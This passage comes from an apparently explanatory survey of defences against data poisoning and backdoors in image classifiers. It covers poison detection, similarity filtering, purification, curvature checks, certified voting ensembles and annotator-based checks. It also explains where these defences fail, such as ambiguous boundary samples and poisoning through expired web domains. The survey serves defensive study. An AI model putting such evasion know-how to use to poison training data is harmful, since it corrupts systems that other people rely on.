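and a low score means a strong influence. For each image, Carlini averaged the scores of the five closest neighbours by this measure. Many other images influence an ordinary image a little, whereas an image on the path closely follows a few others.

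With FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% poison, clean images averaged about 0.02 on this measure, and every poisoned image scored below 0.0002. The measure separated the two groups perfectly in every task Carlini examined where the attack had worked. Where the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. Removing those did not significantly change accuracy. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which also change together.

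The defence doubles the training time, since the victim has to train once to find the poison and again without it. Carlini doesn't say whether the tests included GAN-made paths, but the signal should also appear with them because it comes from how the label spreads, not from the pixels. He expects future attacks to defeat this defence too.

This kind of monitoring detects chains of samples, so it offers little protection against labelled in-between samples. When the attacker supplies the labels, no label has to spread from one poisoned boot to the next. The predictions for the poisoned boots would change along with the predictions for all the genuine boots and sneakers nearby, as they do for any hard example.

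### Similarity to known poison

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10 they used 22, with two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a feature vector. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between training image $i$ and confirmed image $j$, the estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

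$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for confirmed poison and 0 for confirmed clean images, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes every image with an estimate of at least one half. It fits no parameters to the 22 images, which would be too few to train a detector.

The researchers tested it on seven clean-label attacks, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. The first three attacks in the table target a single test image, and the others plant backdoors.

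| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, three triggers | 89.7–93.8% | 27.2–46.2% |

Against the first three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. With one gradient-matching setting, SAGE and an earlier defence called EPIC both reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but EPIC discarded about 20,000 images and SAGE about 900. SAGE did less well on TinyImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, but it still lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

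Accuracy fell by about five percentage points in the gradient-matching tests. Discarding data probably didn't cause the drop, because accuracy fell about as much with a defence that removed only 205 to 242 images. SAGE also discarded between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when the confirmed clean images it was given didn't cover the classes evenly.

All seven attacks make small changes to genuine images or add a patch, and none uses generated boundary samples. SAGE would have difficulty with ambiguous boots because an expert couldn't confirm one as poison by looking at it, and the images most similar to a confirmed one would include genuine boots that resemble high-top sneakers. SAGE might still work if the generator left the same trace in all its images.

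Even ordinary clean-label poison is hard to confirm. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of correctly labeled poisoned images. They also warn that an attacker could make the poisoned samples less alike, so a few confirmed ones would no longer represent the rest.

*PureVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans images without first detecting poison. An encoder represents each image with entries from a fixed list of 512 learned patterns, and a decoder redraws the image from them, which removes faint perturbations that match no entry. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, this almost completely stopped the clean-label attacks tested. The method is unlikely to help against ambiguous samples, because their ambiguity is in the shape of the object, and a shoe that could be a boot or a sneaker still looks like either after it is redrawn.

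### Curvature and smoother classifiers

A backdoor makes a classifier unusually sensitive to one pattern. Granziol looks for this sensitivity in the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. In networks with a strong backdoor, the direction of greatest curvature often resembled the trigger. The tests used small patches and image warping, with no in-between samples. The method checks a trained model for a backdoor but doesn't identify the poisoned images, and Granziol gives no error rate for it.

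Granziol's theory suggests that ambiguous poison would be hard to find this way. For the kernel model described earlier, poison at distance $r$ from a test input adds curvature of

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in the prediction and $\ell$ the length scale. For the same change in the prediction, poison at a distance of $\ell/10$ adds only a hundredth of the curvature that poison at $\ell$ adds. Poison near a boundary can lie very close to the inputs it affects. It also consists of many different images, so there is no common pattern to which the classifier would become sensitive.

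Granziol also penalises the classifier during training for being too sensitive to its input, which makes it smoother. With 2% poison, strengthening this penalty tenfold reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82.1% to 6.6%, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long with the strong penalty raised accuracy to 79.1% and the backdoor's success rate to 70.7%. So the penalty seems to have worked partly by keeping the network from learning fine detail, whether genuine or poisoned. Greater smoothness wouldn't necessarily stop ambiguous poison, which can shift even a straight-line boundary.

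### Letting many classifiers vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) limit the effect of poison without detecting it. They split the training set into $k$ parts, train a separate classifier on each, and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part using only that sample's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Inserting a sample therefore leaves all the others in their original parts and can change at most one classifier's vote, whatever the sample looks like.

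Suppose 50 classifiers judge a picture of a sneaker, and 31 vote for "sneaker", 15 for "boot" and 4 for "sandal". The most an inserted sample can do is turn one vote for "sneaker" into a vote for "boot", which reduces the lead of 16 by two. After eight insertions, the two classes have 23 votes each. If ties go to "sneaker", the prediction is guaranteed to survive eight insertions, and a ninth might change it. In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and its closest rival $n_2$, the guarantee covers

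$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, or $\lfloor (n_1 - n_2 - 1)/2 \rfloor$ if ties go to the rival. Replacing a genuine sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the attacker in the example could replace four samples without changing the prediction.

This guarantee holds whether or not the poison is detectable, so it applies fully to ambiguous samples. But it is weakest for ambiguous test images, which are the first to be affected when the boundary shifts. If the vote on an image of a high-top sneaker is 26 to 24, for example, the guarantee covers at most one inserted sample.

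Splitting the training set into more parts allows larger guarantees but leaves each classifier less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts of about 1,000 images gave an accuracy of 70.2%, and half of the test images were certified against nine insertions or deletions, or 0.018% of the training set. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and half of the test images were certified against only five. Digits are much easier to learn from little data, and on MNIST, 1,200 parts gave an accuracy of 95.9%, with half of the test images certified against 448 insertions or deletions, or 0.75% of the training set.

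Two later methods improved the figures. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several times as many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data, with each part about as large as before. An inserted sample can then change several votes, but the total number of votes is proportionally larger. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every classifier, including those that first voted for another class, chooses between the two leading classes. The best results came from also training several networks on each part and averaging their outputs. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly when each classifier trains on about a fiftieth of the data.

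| Method | Up to 5 changes | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation, 16 times the basic training | 60.6% | 48.9% | 19.9% |
| Run-off, 16 networks per part | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Run-off, 32 networks per part | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The last row requires 1,600 networks. Its large gain over the row above is also surprising, because the same doubling on a traffic-sign dataset changed the results by less than half a percentage point.

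Many of the attacks described earlier used more samples than even these figures cover. Carlini's paths needed about 50 images on CIFAR-10, and pGAN replaced 400 digits. Splitting the training data into 50 parts can never guarantee a prediction against more than 25 insertions. An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail, since a single poisoned sample rarely changes a classifier's vote, but the guarantee doesn't prove that it will.

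Guarantees against changed labels are much larger. Levine and Feizi split the training set into 1,000 parts and certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label changes, at an accuracy of 89.0%. Earlier work had assumed that one label change was enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculated how many changes each classifier can withstand. For very wide networks on CIFAR-10, its guarantee with 10 parts was up to 26.5% larger than the older kind with 1,000 parts.

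Both results are limited to attacks that change only the labels, so they don't cover inserted boot images or paths of unlabelled images. Levine and Feizi's version learns its features from all the images, without their labels, on the assumption that the images are genuine.

If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* holds, voting among classifiers is within a constant factor of the best possible defence against inserted samples, provided that each classifier needs no more data than the best possible learning method. Much better guarantees would then have to come mainly from classifiers that learn more from a small sample.

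### What filters discard

Genuine data also contains boots that look like high-tops and 3s that look like 5s, and a classifier needs them to learn the boundary between the classes. Smutny warns that too much filtering can leave a class without enough variety, and the bell-curve example shows how large the damage can be.

Suppose a defender suspects the "+" class and discards every "+" example between −0.5 and 0.5. This removes all the poison at 0, along with 24% of the genuine "+" examples. The estimated "+" mean rises to 1.29, and the midpoint classifier's boundary moves to 0.147. The error rate on "+" rises from 15.9% to 19.7%, an increase about six times as large as the 0.6 percentage points that the poison, at 5% of the class, would have added to the error rate on "−".

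Discarding the same range from both classes keeps the boundary at 0 but still removes a quarter of the data. If a strict loss filter removes every example on the wrong side of the boundary, 16% of the data disappears and the two classes no longer overlap. Logistic regression trained on the rest would assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to inputs almost on the boundary, although their true probability is close to one half. Its accuracy might not change, so testing accuracy alone could miss the problem.

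### Annotators, soft labels and records of origin

A defender can have several people label ambiguous samples independently instead of discarding them. If viewers are equally likely to choose either of two classes, five annotators will disagree on about 94% of such images. The votes can then serve as a soft label, which does not push an undecided classifier towards either class. The attacker no longer chooses the label, and the image stays in the training set. This requires five times as much labelling, unless the defender limits it to images that a classifier or a first annotator is unsure about. Limiting it this way will miss some images, since classifiers are often confident about images that people disagree about.

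New labels can also expose poison that is visible only across many examples. Hundreds of ambiguous shoes nearly all labeled "boot" are suspicious, even though no single label is. In the bell-curve example with 5% of the "+" class at 0, about 66% of the training examples within 0.1 of the boundary are labeled "+", although the true share is about half. Suppose a defender has new annotators label 100 of these examples, and the new labels split evenly between the classes. If the original labels were fair, 66 or more of the 100 would be "+" only about once in a thousand times. The test works only if one region contains enough poison to create a noticeable imbalance, and an imbalance can have an innocent cause, such as a supplier that sells only boots.

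Extra annotators don't help when people agree with the attacker's label, as they nearly always did with the starting images for guided diffusion poisoning. They also don't help much in semi-supervised learning, because labelling all the data would defeat the purpose of the method. Carlini suggests using automatic filters to select a small number of unlabelled images for a person to check quickly.

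Records of where each sample came from make the test for one-sided labels more useful, because a defender can compare suppliers and remove everything from one that looks dishonest. The records could also strengthen voting. If the defender puts all of a supplier's samples in the same part, that supplier can change only one vote, however many samples it sends. In the example with 31 votes against 15, the prediction would stay the same despite eight dishonest suppliers, instead of eight poisoned samples. This works only if an attacker can't pose as many different suppliers and each part still contains enough examples of every class.

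A web address is not a sufficient record of a file's origin. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a very large image collection by buying expired web domains that the collection still linked to. A checksum of each file, taken when the collection was made, would reveal if the file was later replaced, but not whether the original was already poisoned.
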